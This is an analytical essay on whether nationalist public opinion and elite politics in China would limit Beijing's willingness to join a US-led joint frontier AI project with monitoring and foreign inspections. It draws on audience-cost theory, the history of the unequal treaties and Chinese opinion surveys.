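# Nationalist public opinion as a constraint on Chinese leaders' cooperation with the United States

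## What a joint AI project would ask of Beijing, and who in China could object

China's leaders face no competitive national elections, but many of their citizens are committed nationalists, and scholars disagree about how far public opinion limits what Beijing can concede to foreign powers, above all to the United States. Under plans for sharing control of artificial intelligence (AI), Beijing might join the United States in building the most powerful AI systems, accept fewer votes than Washington, report how much computing power its laboratories use, and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Could Xi Jinping and his colleagues agree to these terms without weakening their political position at home?

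### What Beijing would have to accept

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) defines it more narrowly, as general models that take more computing power to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. When Belfield wrote, the threshold was about 10^26 arithmetic operations for one training run. Runs of that size need enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so plans for supervising AI tend to focus on chips and data centres, which outsiders can count.

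In a joint project, the United States and China, perhaps with others, would develop frontier AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) sketched an early version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, in which a single, heavily guarded facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI and every member state would ban such work on its own soil. They thought the United States and China might champion it, and suggested Singapore as host because it has good relations with both. Belfield thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable and would prefer the United States to build with its allies. No such project exists. By September 2026 the two governments had agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

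China might well have a junior role in a project like this, with less control, access or credit than the leading partner. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and eight allies would join it as founders. China could join later by buying shares from a pool of 23 percent, open to every other country and to companies. Even if Beijing bought the whole pool, it could not block a decision by itself, because ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which Washington has alone, and major ones need two-thirds of the votes plus two-thirds of the founders. All the project's data centres would be in founding countries.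 Forethought left Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but presumed that Washington would refuse to let China be a founder.

A monitored role means joining under continuous measurement by outsiders. For example, a Chinese company might regularly report how it had used its chips, and outsiders would compare the reports with the building's electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment this could involve: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The equipment is meant to confirm what a data centre has been doing without revealing the models, data or code inside it. Much of this equipment still needs to be built or seriously tested.

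An inspected role goes further, because foreign or international personnel may enter Chinese sites or examine Chinese systems. In the simplest case, a visiting team walks through a data centre and counts the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) pairs this check with continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, and judge these methods, which depend on people, to be the closest to ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably rely on them, which is awkward for Beijing because a foreign official questioning Chinese engineers could attract far more attention than a sensor in a server hall.

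China could be an equal partner in a project where both sides inspect each other, or a junior partner that isn't inspected at all. A Chinese audience's reaction might depend heavily on the combination of status and inspection, for reasons that go back to the nineteenth century.

### The century of humiliation

Chinese people call the years from the First Opium War (1839–1842) to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 the "century of humiliation". Britain won the war and imposed the Treaty of Nanjing. Other Western powers and Japan followed with their own treaties. The United States obtained its first in 1844, which gave it the same privileges Britain had won.

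These agreements are usually called the unequal treaties. According to the historian Wang Ke-wen, most of the harm came from two principles, negotiated tariffs and extraterritoriality, which bound China but not Britain. Negotiated tariffs meant that China needed foreign consent to set its own import duties. Extraterritoriality meant that a foreigner who committed a crime in China was tried by his own country's consul under his own country's law. China later also let foreigners manage its customs service, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site.

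The Chinese Maritime Customs Service is the closest historical parallel to an inspected role in AI, and it began as a technical fix. Rebels seized Shanghai in the early 1850s and drove out the Chinese customs collectors, as Horowitz recounts in an essay on the service's records. Foreign diplomats feared that the whole treaty system might break down if nobody collected the duties. In 1854 foreign inspectors took over the work as a temporary measure. They did it well, local Qing officials approved, and the arrangement outlived the rebellion and grew into the customs service. Its competence did not make it acceptable to Chinese nationalists, who were challenging it in the 1920s and 1930s, when it still had a foreign inspectorate, as Donna Brunero describes in a history of the service.

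A critic of a joint AI project could cite that story, in which foreigners arrived to measure a technical matter for a short while and stayed for generations. The comparison is weak because the Qing signed after military defeat and got no matching rights over Britain, whereas a modern Chinese government would join by choice and could demand to inspect American data centres in return. Reciprocal inspection would make the arrangement much less humiliating. The junior role in Forethought's draft would preserve more of the humiliation, because the votes would be formally unequal.

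The Chinese state has worked hard to keep memories of the 1850s alive. *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (Wang 2008) traces this effort to the aftermath of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Deng Xiaoping, then China's dominant leader, concluded that the party's worst mistake of the decade had been its neglect of political education. In March 1991 the party leader Jiang Zemin wrote to the education minister asking for lessons in modern Chinese history from kindergarten to university. Two official documents followed in August, and in 1994 the Central Committee issued an outline that extended the "Patriotic Education Campaign" to all of society.

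Under Mao Zedong, textbooks presented modern history as a class struggle that the party won, with foreign invasion as a secondary cause of China's troubles. Wang cites a finding that the National Library of China recorded no new books on "national humiliation" between 1947 and 1990. Textbooks published from 1992 on put foreign aggression at the centre and showed China as a victim. Modern history became a compulsory high school course of 99 hours. In 1995 the government named 100 model sites for patriotic visits, 40 of which commemorated wars or conflicts with foreign countries.

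The campaign also tied the party's own standing to the end of foreign supervision. In a speech for the party's eightieth anniversary in 2001, Jiang credited it with abolishing the unequal treaties and ending what he called "the history of humiliating diplomacy". Having claimed credit for sending foreign inspectors home, the party is especially vulnerable if it invites new ones in, whatever the technical merits, because critics can quote its own speeches against it.

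Wang's evidence is mostly documents, textbooks and monuments, which establish what the state taught but are weaker evidence of how much people absorbed. Still, the grievance is older than the campaign. Writers used the language of national humiliation in the late Qing and under the Republic, and it continued in Taiwan after 1949. Wang also points to the Chinese students in Western countries who came out to defend Beijing over Tibet in 2008 despite easy access to foreign news. The schooling has also had decades to take effect. People who entered high school in 1992 are now about fifty, and everyone who came through school after them has taken some version of the same course.

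### Who governs

The Communist Party of China governs the country, and voters cannot remove it. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes the political structure. The party has about 100 million members and a Central Committee of 205. The Politburo is drawn from that committee and had 23 members in April 2026. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee are the top decision-makers. Provincial congresses and other bodies choose the nearly 3,000 delegates to the national legislature, the National People's Congress, from lists that the party draws up.

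Xi Jinping has led the party and chaired the commission that commands its armed forces since 2012, and has been president since 2013. Only the presidency had a written term limit, of two consecutive terms. The legislature removed it in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Communist Party Absorbs More of the State* (2018). The presidency carries little power, but removing its limit suggested that Xi would not follow the custom since 2002 of party leaders retiring after two terms. He took a third term as party leader in 2022. A party congress in the second half of 2027 will decide who leads the party next, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes a fourth term for Xi as widely expected.

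An American president who wanted to join such a project would have to consider Congress and the next election. Xi faces no opposition party, and China's legislature almost never rejects a proposal, so any domestic resistance would have to come from elsewhere.

### Who could object

The general public is the largest group that could object, and the least organised. Most people may never hear of a limit on training runs, and those who do cannot vote on it.

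Online nationalists are a smaller, attentive group, and they are not simply a tool of the government. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, interviewed by The Diplomat about the 2014 book *Powerful Patriots*, said that nationalists often attack the government as too weak, soft or corrupt to defend the country. A senior Chinese diplomat had told Weiss, "I'm worried. Public opinion is more and more influential." An activist said instead that the government uses nationalists when they suit its purpose and suppresses them when they do not. The diplomat's and the activist's remarks, which date from early in Xi's rule, could both be true.

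The military and the security services would have professional reasons to object, apart from national pride. Inspectors and sensors might come close to computers that the army uses or hopes to use. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a promise, borrowed from Cold War arms control, that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and signals collection when these are used to check compliance. It also provides channels for insiders to report violations. Counter-intelligence officers would probably not welcome either provision. However, the army formally serves the party rather than the state, and Xi has spent years purging its commanders. By October 2026, the commission that runs the army had one member besides Xi, General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News.

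Technology firms would probably be split. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and a company's models and code are among its most valuable property. A monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would end a firm's own frontier research. But members of Forethought's project would gain the right to buy the most advanced chips, which US export controls restrict, and a firm short of chips might accept extensive monitoring in exchange. Companies have limited room to campaign for or against a project. One department of the party's Central Committee works to win over private business, and another controls industry associations and chambers of commerce.

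The remaining possible objectors are rival elites, senior officials who want Xi's job, a different policy, or protection from the next purge. They need not be ardent nationalists. If a deal looked like an unequal treaty, they could cite patriotism to justify an attack they already wanted to make. The months before a party congress would be a tempting time to do this, but attacking would be dangerous. Between October 2022 and April 2026, the Central Committee lost 14 members, 12 of them by expulsion.

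### How an objection would become a constraint

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or commitment. Concession costs are the damage from accepting terms that people at home see as unfavourable or humiliating, whether or not the leader had promised otherwise.

Nationalists could object to China joining an AI project as the lesser partner on either of two grounds. If Xi had publicly sworn never to admit inspectors, admitting them would break his word. Even if he had said nothing, the terms might look shameful.

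Nationalist opinion can stop the deal only if several conditions hold. Someone in China must be able to punish a leader who cannot be voted out. Citizens must learn of the terms, object to them, and protest online or in the street, despite censorship and policing. The leadership must then fail to calm them, or conclude that the agreement isn't worth what it would take to calm them. Finally, policy has to change. China's past dealings with foreign inspectors and senior partners give some idea of how often public anger gets that far.

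If Xi expects a public backlash, he may turn the project down in private before one can begin. Foreign negotiators would then see a refusal but no protest, and would struggle to tell whether public opinion had influenced the decision.

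## How leaders who face no elections can still be punished

Most research on how domestic audiences constrain leaders abroad concerns threats of war. Much of it starts from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which both leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. Escalating in public therefore makes retreat more damaging for a leader, which gives his opponent a reason to believe him. Once the crisis has begun, military strength has no direct effect in the model, and the leader with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to retreat.

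Fearon thought that democratic leaders would usually have this advantage, since voters can easily punish them at the next election. On this view, Xi Jinping has little to fear from going back on his word, and an American negotiator would have little reason to believe him if he said that people at home would never let him accept foreign inspectors.

### Weeks's three conditions

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that most autocrats are also accountable to someone at home. She named three conditions for audience costs, none of which requires an election: a domestic group can coordinate to punish the leader, that group disapproves when the leader backs down, and foreigners can see that the leader risks punishment.

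The main difficulty in punishing an autocratic leader is coordination. Weeks compares it to the stag hunt, a standard game theory problem in which hunters can bring down a stag together, but anyone who goes after it alone catches nothing and would have done better hunting rabbits. An official likewise wants to join a move against the leader only if enough colleagues will join too. Officials who fear the leader's police can't freely ask each other. Out of fear or conformity, they express opinions they don't hold, which is called preference falsification, so they may all want the leader gone without knowing that the others do.

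Whether senior officials can remove a leader depends largely on who controls the police and appointments to top offices. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev, but only once they were sure of support from the KGB (the secret police), majorities in the party's two leading bodies, and party officials across the country. Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and the KGB was independent enough of him to keep the plot secret. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had risked little by supporting his removal. Joseph Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, used the intelligence services to find dissenters. Saddam and Kim Il Sung also filled top offices with relatives and loyalists, who could expect to lose their positions if their patron lost power.

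Weeks offers two reasons why an audience might dislike a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. A failed bluff damages the country's reputation, which makes later bargaining harder, and it suggests that the leader isn't very good at the job. Neither reason depends on democracy, so members of a politburo might disapprove as much as voters would.

Foreigners can usually tell that officials could remove a leader, and they don't need to know what each official thinks of a policy. In 1963, readers of the London *Times* could follow Khrushchev's troubles as the paper reported a crisis in April and announced in May that he would keep his job. The risk of removal is harder to judge in new democracies and unstable dictatorships, because outsiders can't yet tell whether the formal rules hold.

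This condition is essential for a threat, which works only if the other side believes it, but it matters much less for a concession. If Chinese officials would punish Xi for admitting inspectors, he would have a reason to refuse whether or not anyone in Washington knew about the danger.

### The test on military disputes

To test the argument, Weeks sorted regimes using a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party regime, a ruling party controls most access to office, and its elites can, in principle, act together against the leader. In a personalist regime, the leader controls appointments and security so closely that elites can hardly do this. Members of a military junta can also act together against their leader, and Argentina's junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Weeks also separated monarchies ruled by the royal family together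 from those ruled by the king alone, and expected audience costs only in the family-ruled ones.

Weeks used a record of threats and uses of force between states to examine whether targets responded with military action in 1,582 disputes that began after 1945. Targets should resist less often when they believe the challenger.

When all autocracies were counted as one group, targets resisted democracies less often than autocracies, as Fearon's argument predicts. But when Weeks divided the autocracies by type, democracies had no advantage over single-party regimes. After adjusting for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, Weeks estimated that targets resisted democracies and single-party regimes about 27 percent of the time, military regimes 37 percent and personalist regimes 48 percent. Chance could explain the gap between military regimes and democracies, but it is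 unlikely to explain the gap between personalist regimes and democracies.

This evidence is indirect, because Weeks did not observe officials punishing anyone and inferred the risk of punishment from how foreign governments behaved. Those governments might resist a personalist dictator for other reasons, perhaps because his army is weaker than it looks or because he cares less about the dispute. Weeks found little support for the first possibility, since a challenger's share of military capabilities didn't predict resistance in the rest of the sample. The result also held when Weeks dropped China and other frequent disputants from the data, so it doesn't depend on China. But it's an average over many countries, which makes it weak evidence about China in particular.

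### Where Xi's China falls

Weeks's data end in 1999 and classify China as a single-party regime. If that classification still holds, Xi should face audience costs roughly as large as an American president's. But much has changed since 1999, and two of Geddes's coding questions are especially useful for judging how much: whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus, and whether high office depends on his favour.

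Xi's purges have nearly emptied the military commission he chairs. Since January 2018 the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots, has answered to that commission alone. Khrushchev had no comparable control over armed forces. The expulsions from the Central Committee suggest that a seat there depends at least partly on Xi's favour. Since Xi has stayed past two terms, an ambitious official can no longer just wait for the next leader.

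Some evidence suggests that Xi could still be punished. China still has a Politburo and a Central Committee that could, on paper, replace him, and a party that reaches into every locality and controls most careers. Weeks lists repeated purges as one sign to foreigners that a leader rules alone, but Xi's purges may also mean that he still feels threatened, since a leader who felt entirely safe would have less need to keep purging.

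China is probably now best classed as a hybrid, a ruling party under a personal ruler. Weeks put such hybrids in the personalist group because their leaders are more likely than other leaders to control appointments and the police.

If that is the right group for China, then by Weeks's logic Xi should face less risk of punishment for going back on his word than Jiang Zemin would have. Officials who disliked a deal with Washington would find it dangerous to say so to each other, and those who owe their careers to Xi might lose them if he fell. The same logic implies that Xi has a weaker position in negotiations. Khrushchev could plausibly have told an American president that his colleagues would not accept a proposal, but foreigners have less reason to believe this from a leader who has spent years removing colleagues.

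The prediction would hold only as long as Xi keeps control. Moving against him is a stag hunt in which each official waits for a sign that others are ready, so opposition can form suddenly. A serious illness or a disputed succession might be that sign, and officials could then use a deal that had been safe to sign as a charge against him. It's hard to know from outside how close officials are to that point, and they don't know either, because they hide their real views from one another (preference falsification).

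### Voters, colleagues and crowds

In an autocracy, colleagues, generals and security chiefs usually punish leaders, whereas in a democracy voters do, with help from opposition parties, legislators and journalists. Weeks assumes that autocrats and their elites cooperate to keep everyone else out of politics, so the Chinese public hardly figures in her theory. But the public can still play a part through protest, which Jessica Chen Weiss studies. A large protest might frighten leaders directly, and it might also give nervous officials the signal they had been waiting for to act against them.

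Elections set a timetable for punishing democratic leaders. An American president's approval may fall within days, but he can usually stay in office until the next election. Autocrats have no such timetable. The *Times* reported domestic criticism of Khrushchev soon after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba in 1962, and his colleagues removed him two years later. The delay makes it hard to say how much the withdrawal contributed to his removal, but the case illustrates how rivals can wait to use a concession against a leader until they are ready to act.

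Foreigners can see a democratic leader's trouble in polls and elections, but they hear of a politburo's quarrels mostly as rumour. *The Watchful Eye* (Slantchev 2004) takes up an argument by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who noted that democracies remove their leaders more easily but treat them much less harshly afterwards. A fallen autocrat may face prison or worse, so even a small risk of removal could weigh heavily on him.

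Voters can also punish leaders only for what they find out about. Slantchev built a model of this problem with a leader, an opposition and citizens who can't directly tell whether a policy is good. The citizens want to punish a leader only for policies they would have rejected if they had known what he knew, not for honest mistakes. An opposition could warn them, but it also wants power, so they can't just take its word. Where repression is easy, the opposition backs whatever the government does, so citizens learn nothing from its support. In both democracies and autocracies, politicians alone fail to inform citizens well enough for audience costs to arise. Free media can solve this problem in democracies, even if their reporting is noisy and somewhat biased.

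Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only in countries with both a robust opposition and widespread, effective media. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* adds that audience costs depend on historical rivalries and on the rules for appointing and removing the executive. China lacks a free press and a legal opposition, so its ordinary citizens are badly placed to judge the terms of an AI agreement. But China has several historical rivalries, so some citizens may care a great deal about who the partner is. Senior officials can learn what Xi has signed without the press.

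Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders argued in 2020 that domestic audiences normally constrain democratic leaders more than autocrats, but that autocrats have greater freedom to create or escape these constraints. A Chinese leader who wants to look constrained can let newspapers publish a red line and students march in support of it, or can keep both quiet to leave room for compromise. An American president has no such control over the press or the opposition. This makes Chinese public anger hard to interpret from abroad, since it may be visible partly because the government chose to allow it.

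### Do leaders really pay for empty threats?

All of this assumes that audiences punish leaders for backing down, and critics doubt that this happens often. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for examples and found hardly any. They concentrated on democracies threatening autocracies and chose cases that should have suited the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. They class the Suez crisis of 1956, which had the clearest ultimatum, as a case in which the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish the retreat.

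Snyder and Borghard explain this partly by arguing that leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory requires. Instead, leaders warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and keep their options open. If they have to retreat, they can make many excuses, such as that the other side's action wasn't quite the one they had warned against or that circumstances have changed. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment in which audience costs for an American president fell sharply when the president could point to new information. A Chinese leader with a state press could presumably spread such excuses even more easily.

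They also argue that the public cares more about what a leader does than about whether he said he would do it. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When people did punish a retreat, they had generally wanted a hard line from the start. In 1898, for example, Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, committed himself to a firm position by publishing his diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought he had made it hard for himself to back down. But the British public was already furious at the French advance, and cabinet hard-liners were pressing him to stand firm. Public anger pushed Salisbury into the commitment, so it probably wasn't caused by it.

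Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be punished severely for empty threats avoid making them, so the most severe punishments never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard accept this problem but think the defence overstates it, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and historians can check what happened to them. Snyder and Borghard's own cases provide little direct evidence about autocrats, because the leaders making the threats were democratic.

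The statistical evidence also has problems. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) re-examines the data sets most often used to show that democratic threats work better, and finds few successful democratic threats in them. Many of the recorded disputes involved no threat of the relevant kind. This weakens both Fearon's claim of a democratic advantage and Weeks's test. Weeks's data include uses of force as well as threats, so a border skirmish can count as a challenge even if no leader has publicly promised anything. Single-party regimes and democracies might look alike in such data because audience costs had little to do with either group's results. That wouldn't explain why personalist regimes met more resistance, but it leaves more room for explanations other than audience costs.

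A recent experiment gives Weeks more support. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about an imaginary Country A that objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Some respondents read that an elected government led Country A, and others that a dictator did. The leader took no action in any version, but in half of them he had first threatened to remove the base by force. The researchers asked respondents whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

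An empty threat cut the share of Americans who expected the leader's public to approve by 27.1 percentage points for the democracy and 30.0 points for the dictatorship. The gap between the two drops could easily be chance. Before respondents learned how the story ended, the threat also made them more likely to expect an attack, by similar amounts for both regimes. So these Americans thought a dictator's people would mind his retreat, and they took his threats about as seriously as an elected leader's.

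The experiment measured foreigners' beliefs about approval, not punishment, and a dictator's people may disapprove of him without being able to do anything about it. The respondents were also members of the public rather than officials who negotiate with Beijing. They read about a "dictator" without learning whether he shared power with a party, so the experiment did not test Weeks's central distinction. However, Takei and colleagues cite experiments that found signs of audience costs among people in China and Russia.

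### Breaking a promise and accepting bad terms

Critics of audience cost theory accept that leaders can be punished for looking weak. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, but they don't want to call the resulting punishment an audience cost. They point out that Fearon made the same distinction in 1994, between the punishment for conceding the issue at stake and the additional punishment for having escalated first.

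Leaders may be punished for making a concession (a concession cost) as well as for breaking a public commitment (an audience cost). Evidence against audience costs therefore does little to reassure a Chinese leader who is considering an unpopular deal. If anything, it suggests that he should worry more about the deal's terms than about his past speeches.

*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) experimentally separated two reasons people may disapprove of a leader who threatens force and then backs down. They may dislike the inconsistency, or they may dislike the threat itself, in which case the leader pays what the paper calls a belligerence cost. The standard experiment compares this leader with one who never gets involved, so researchers may attribute all of the disapproval to inconsistency. The paper's results suggest that earlier experiments overestimated how much people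 care about inconsistency. The balance between the two kinds of disapproval also varied considerably with the leader's constituency.

*Trade Rage* (2021) found something similar in economic policy. Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down from the threat, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices.

Leaders incur a belligerence cost when people punish them for being too aggressive, whereas Chinese nationalists would accuse Xi of being too soft. Grouping the two together requires a broader reading of Kertzer and Brutger. In both cases, people object to the policy itself and would do so even if the leader had kept all his promises.

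Accepting inspectors would mainly expose Xi to a concession cost of this kind. Even if he had never mentioned inspections before, a nationalist could compare the inspectors to the foreigners who ran China's customs service, and a rival could repeat the comparison in a party meeting. Xi would face an audience cost as well only if he had earlier vowed to keep inspectors out.

A critic might treat the party's boast of having ended humiliating diplomacy as a standing promise to keep foreign supervisors out. But the boast is a general claim about history and doesn't commit anyone to a position on chip counts. Leaders would find it much harder to explain away an explicit vow about AI.

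Beijing can avoid most audience costs by keeping quiet before it negotiates. Silence doesn't reduce a concession cost, which depends on the terms, so Beijing has to get better terms or make the same terms look better. Fearon's logic also gives Beijing a reason to announce a red line early, in the hope that Washington will believe it can't back down. That tactic might not achieve much for a leader as secure as Xi appears to be, because Washington would have little reason to believe a vow he could break without much punishment at home.

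### A simple formula

A rough formula puts these pieces together:

Expected cost = chance that the public or elites learn of the concession × chance that they disapprove × chance that they act together × loss to the leader

In the invented example below, a leader accepts foreign inspectors without having promised to refuse them. Each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. The loss runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst that could happen to a leader personally. The figures are not estimates for any real country.

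| Regime (all numbers invented) | Who punishes | Learn | Disapprove | Act together | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Voters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 8.1 |
| Single-party regime | Party elites | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Personalist regime | Party elites, generals | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.0 |

Weeks gives every row the same chance of disapproval because she saw no reason to expect autocratic audiences to be more forgiving. Party elites act together much less often than voters do, but the single-party leader has more to lose, so his expected loss is close to the democratic leader's. The personalist leader would lose the most, but his expected loss is small because his subordinates can hardly organise.

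If the single-party leader had sworn never to admit inspectors, and breaking this vow raised the chance of disapproval from 0.5 to 0.6, his expected cost would rise from 6.0 to 7.2. The original 6.0 is the concession cost, and the extra 1.2 is the audience cost. The same broken vow would add only 0.2 for the personalist leader.

The personalist result depends heavily on the assumed 2 percent chance of elites acting together. At 10 percent, the expected punishment would be 5.0, and at 20 percent it would be 10.0, more than in the democracy. Foreign analysts would struggle to tell whether the chance in Beijing is 2 percent or 10. The formula can therefore explain why personal rule should reduce the expected punishment for concessions, but it can't establish that the expected punishment is low for Xi.

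The table also leaves out the public in the two autocracies. Suppose that in the personalist regime the public has a 30 percent chance of learning of the deal and a 60 percent chance of disapproving if it does, and that disapproval has a 1 percent chance of leading to protests large enough to topple the leader. The leader's direct expected loss is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 100, or about 0.2. But if the same protests persuaded officials that the leader was vulnerable, and raised the chance of officials acting together from 2 percent to 5 percent, the expected loss from elite punishment would rise from 1.0 to 2.5. In this example, public anger hurts the leader mainly by helping elites coordinate.

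Multiplying the factors also gives a 1 percent chance of losing everything, or 100 points, the same weight as a certain loss of 1 point. A leader who fears prison might disagree and refuse a deal with a small expected loss. The formula also leaves out what it takes to keep the chance of coordination low, such as years of purges and surveillance.

Halving the chance of disapproval would halve the expected punishment in every row. Researchers can also study this chance more directly than the other factors, by asking Chinese citizens.

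## What Chinese citizens think of concessions to foreign powers

Kelley (2019) writes in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* that Chinese officials often cite public outrage when they reject a foreign demand, and that foreign observers are often sceptical. Surveys can test part of the officials' claim. Researchers have asked Chinese citizens how proud they are of their country, how tough a foreign policy they want and how they feel about the United States. A few have also run survey experiments that randomly give respondents different versions of a scenario to see whether people think less of a government that retreats.

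### Pride in China and support for force

Western commentators have long written that rising nationalism, especially among the young, pushes Beijing into tougher policies. In 2017 the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested this with a survey of Beijing residents that he and researchers at Peking University had conducted since 1998. Johnston argued that earlier research had generally lacked a baseline for measuring change.

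ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports that between 2002 and 2015, the survey found a sharp fall in the share of people who strongly agreed that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, and in the share who strongly agreed that everyone should support their government even when it is wrong. More people agreed only somewhat with these statements. Strong agreement that China is better than most countries rose slightly, perhaps because life in Beijing had improved. The share with strongly negative views of the United States hardly changed after 2000.

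Younger people were also less nationalistic than their elders. In 2015, people born before 1979 were more than twice as likely as younger people to agree strongly that everyone should support the government even when it is wrong. The one large exception came in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, when more than 70 percent of young respondents said they would prefer Chinese citizenship to any other, up from about half in 2007. That increase had disappeared by 2015.

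Eurasia Review's *Why Young Chinese Aren't Nationalistic* quotes Johnston's conclusion that rising popular nationalism may not be an important constraint on Chinese foreign policy. The data support the view that nationalism has not been rising, but nationalism that was already strong in 2002 could constrain leaders without growing any stronger.

Jessica Chen Weiss's 2019 study is less reassuring. It draws on five surveys from 1998 to 2016, including the Beijing survey that Johnston used, a poll of 358 members of the elite, and Weiss and Allan Dafoe's survey of 5,445 internet users. Majorities wanted China to rely more on its military and spend more on defence, and were willing to send troops to retake disputed islands. Young people were more hawkish than older people, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still.

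Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Weiss points out that most earlier surveys asked about nationalist identity, not foreign policy. Someone can take no special pride in being Chinese and still want the navy to hold the islands. Johnston's question about supporting the government when it is wrong can also make some hawks look less nationalistic, since an online nationalist who thinks Beijing is too soft might well say no.

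Hawkish answers also depend heavily on the wording. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question made clear that this meant fighting. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes a survey in which the researcher Andrew Chubb asked whether sending troops would be an acceptable option in an unspecified crisis. Only 41 percent said it would be for the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls, and 45 percent for the South China Sea. More than 57 percent supported seeking a negotiated compromise.

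### How people see the United States now

Johnston's and Weiss's data end before the trade war that began in 2018. The most detailed recent figures come from China Pulse, a survey project of the Carter Center and Emory University. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026) reports on a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, and on a pilot with 1,428 people in July and August 2025. Asked to rate their feelings towards the United States from 0 to 100, people gave an average of 37 in the pilot and 34 in the later survey. The share who considered the United States a threat to China's national security rose from 61 to 73 percent. The two surveys questioned different people, which may account for some of that rise.

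Of the people who saw a threat, 83 percent cited Taiwan, 80 percent cited American influence over trade and the international economy, and only 31 percent cited American political values. Yet large majorities of all respondents thought the two countries shared interests in trade (75 percent), global security (71 percent) and technological innovation (68 percent). Frontier AI belongs to at least two of those areas, so people who are hostile to the United States would not necessarily oppose a joint project.

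*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, found similarly mixed views in 2,000 valid responses from July and September 2025. About 79 percent of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's rise. They rated the United States only 2.38 out of 5 for favourability, up from 1.85 a year earlier. They saw the most room for cooperation in trade, and less in technological innovation. CISS's aims include explaining China's policy positions to the world, so its figures call for some caution, but they broadly agree with those of the American-run survey.

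CISS also tested how easily opinions change by having some respondents read positive, neutral or negative news reports before answering questions about the United States. Respondents who read no reports gave the country 41 points out of 100. Those who read negative reports gave it 35, while those who read positive ones gave it 48 and those who read neutral ones gave it 50. A government that controls most of the news could presumably produce similar shifts on a larger scale, although the experiment doesn't show how long they last.

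Scholars also disagree about how well dislike of a country predicts opposition to working with it. In the Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Dimitar Gueorguiev defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation. His survey of Chinese internet users found that hawkishness is related to dislike of the United States but distinct from it. Respondents were also less emotional than posts on the Chinese internet suggest, so foreigners who judge the national mood from viral posts probably overestimate the anger.

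The latest China Pulse survey covered 2,500 adults around the time of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Support for trade cooperation with the United States stayed strong, according to *Wary but Willing* (2026), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

### The expectation of equal treatment

Support for cooperation may depend on the terms. In their companion brief, *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), Zeller and colleagues asked the 2,506 respondents how the trade conflict would end. A balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides was predicted by 57 percent, while 29 percent thought the United States would make great concessions. Only 5 percent thought China would, so terms that plainly favoured Washington would surprise most respondents. These were predictions, however, and people might tolerate an outcome they did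 not expect.

Many people also say they would accept losses to avoid giving in. In one poll, 62 percent wanted China to retaliate if the United States started a new trade war, even if retaliating harmed China's economy. In the CISS survey, 85 percent supported trade countermeasures, and people chose "safeguarding national dignity" as a reason more often than protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations.

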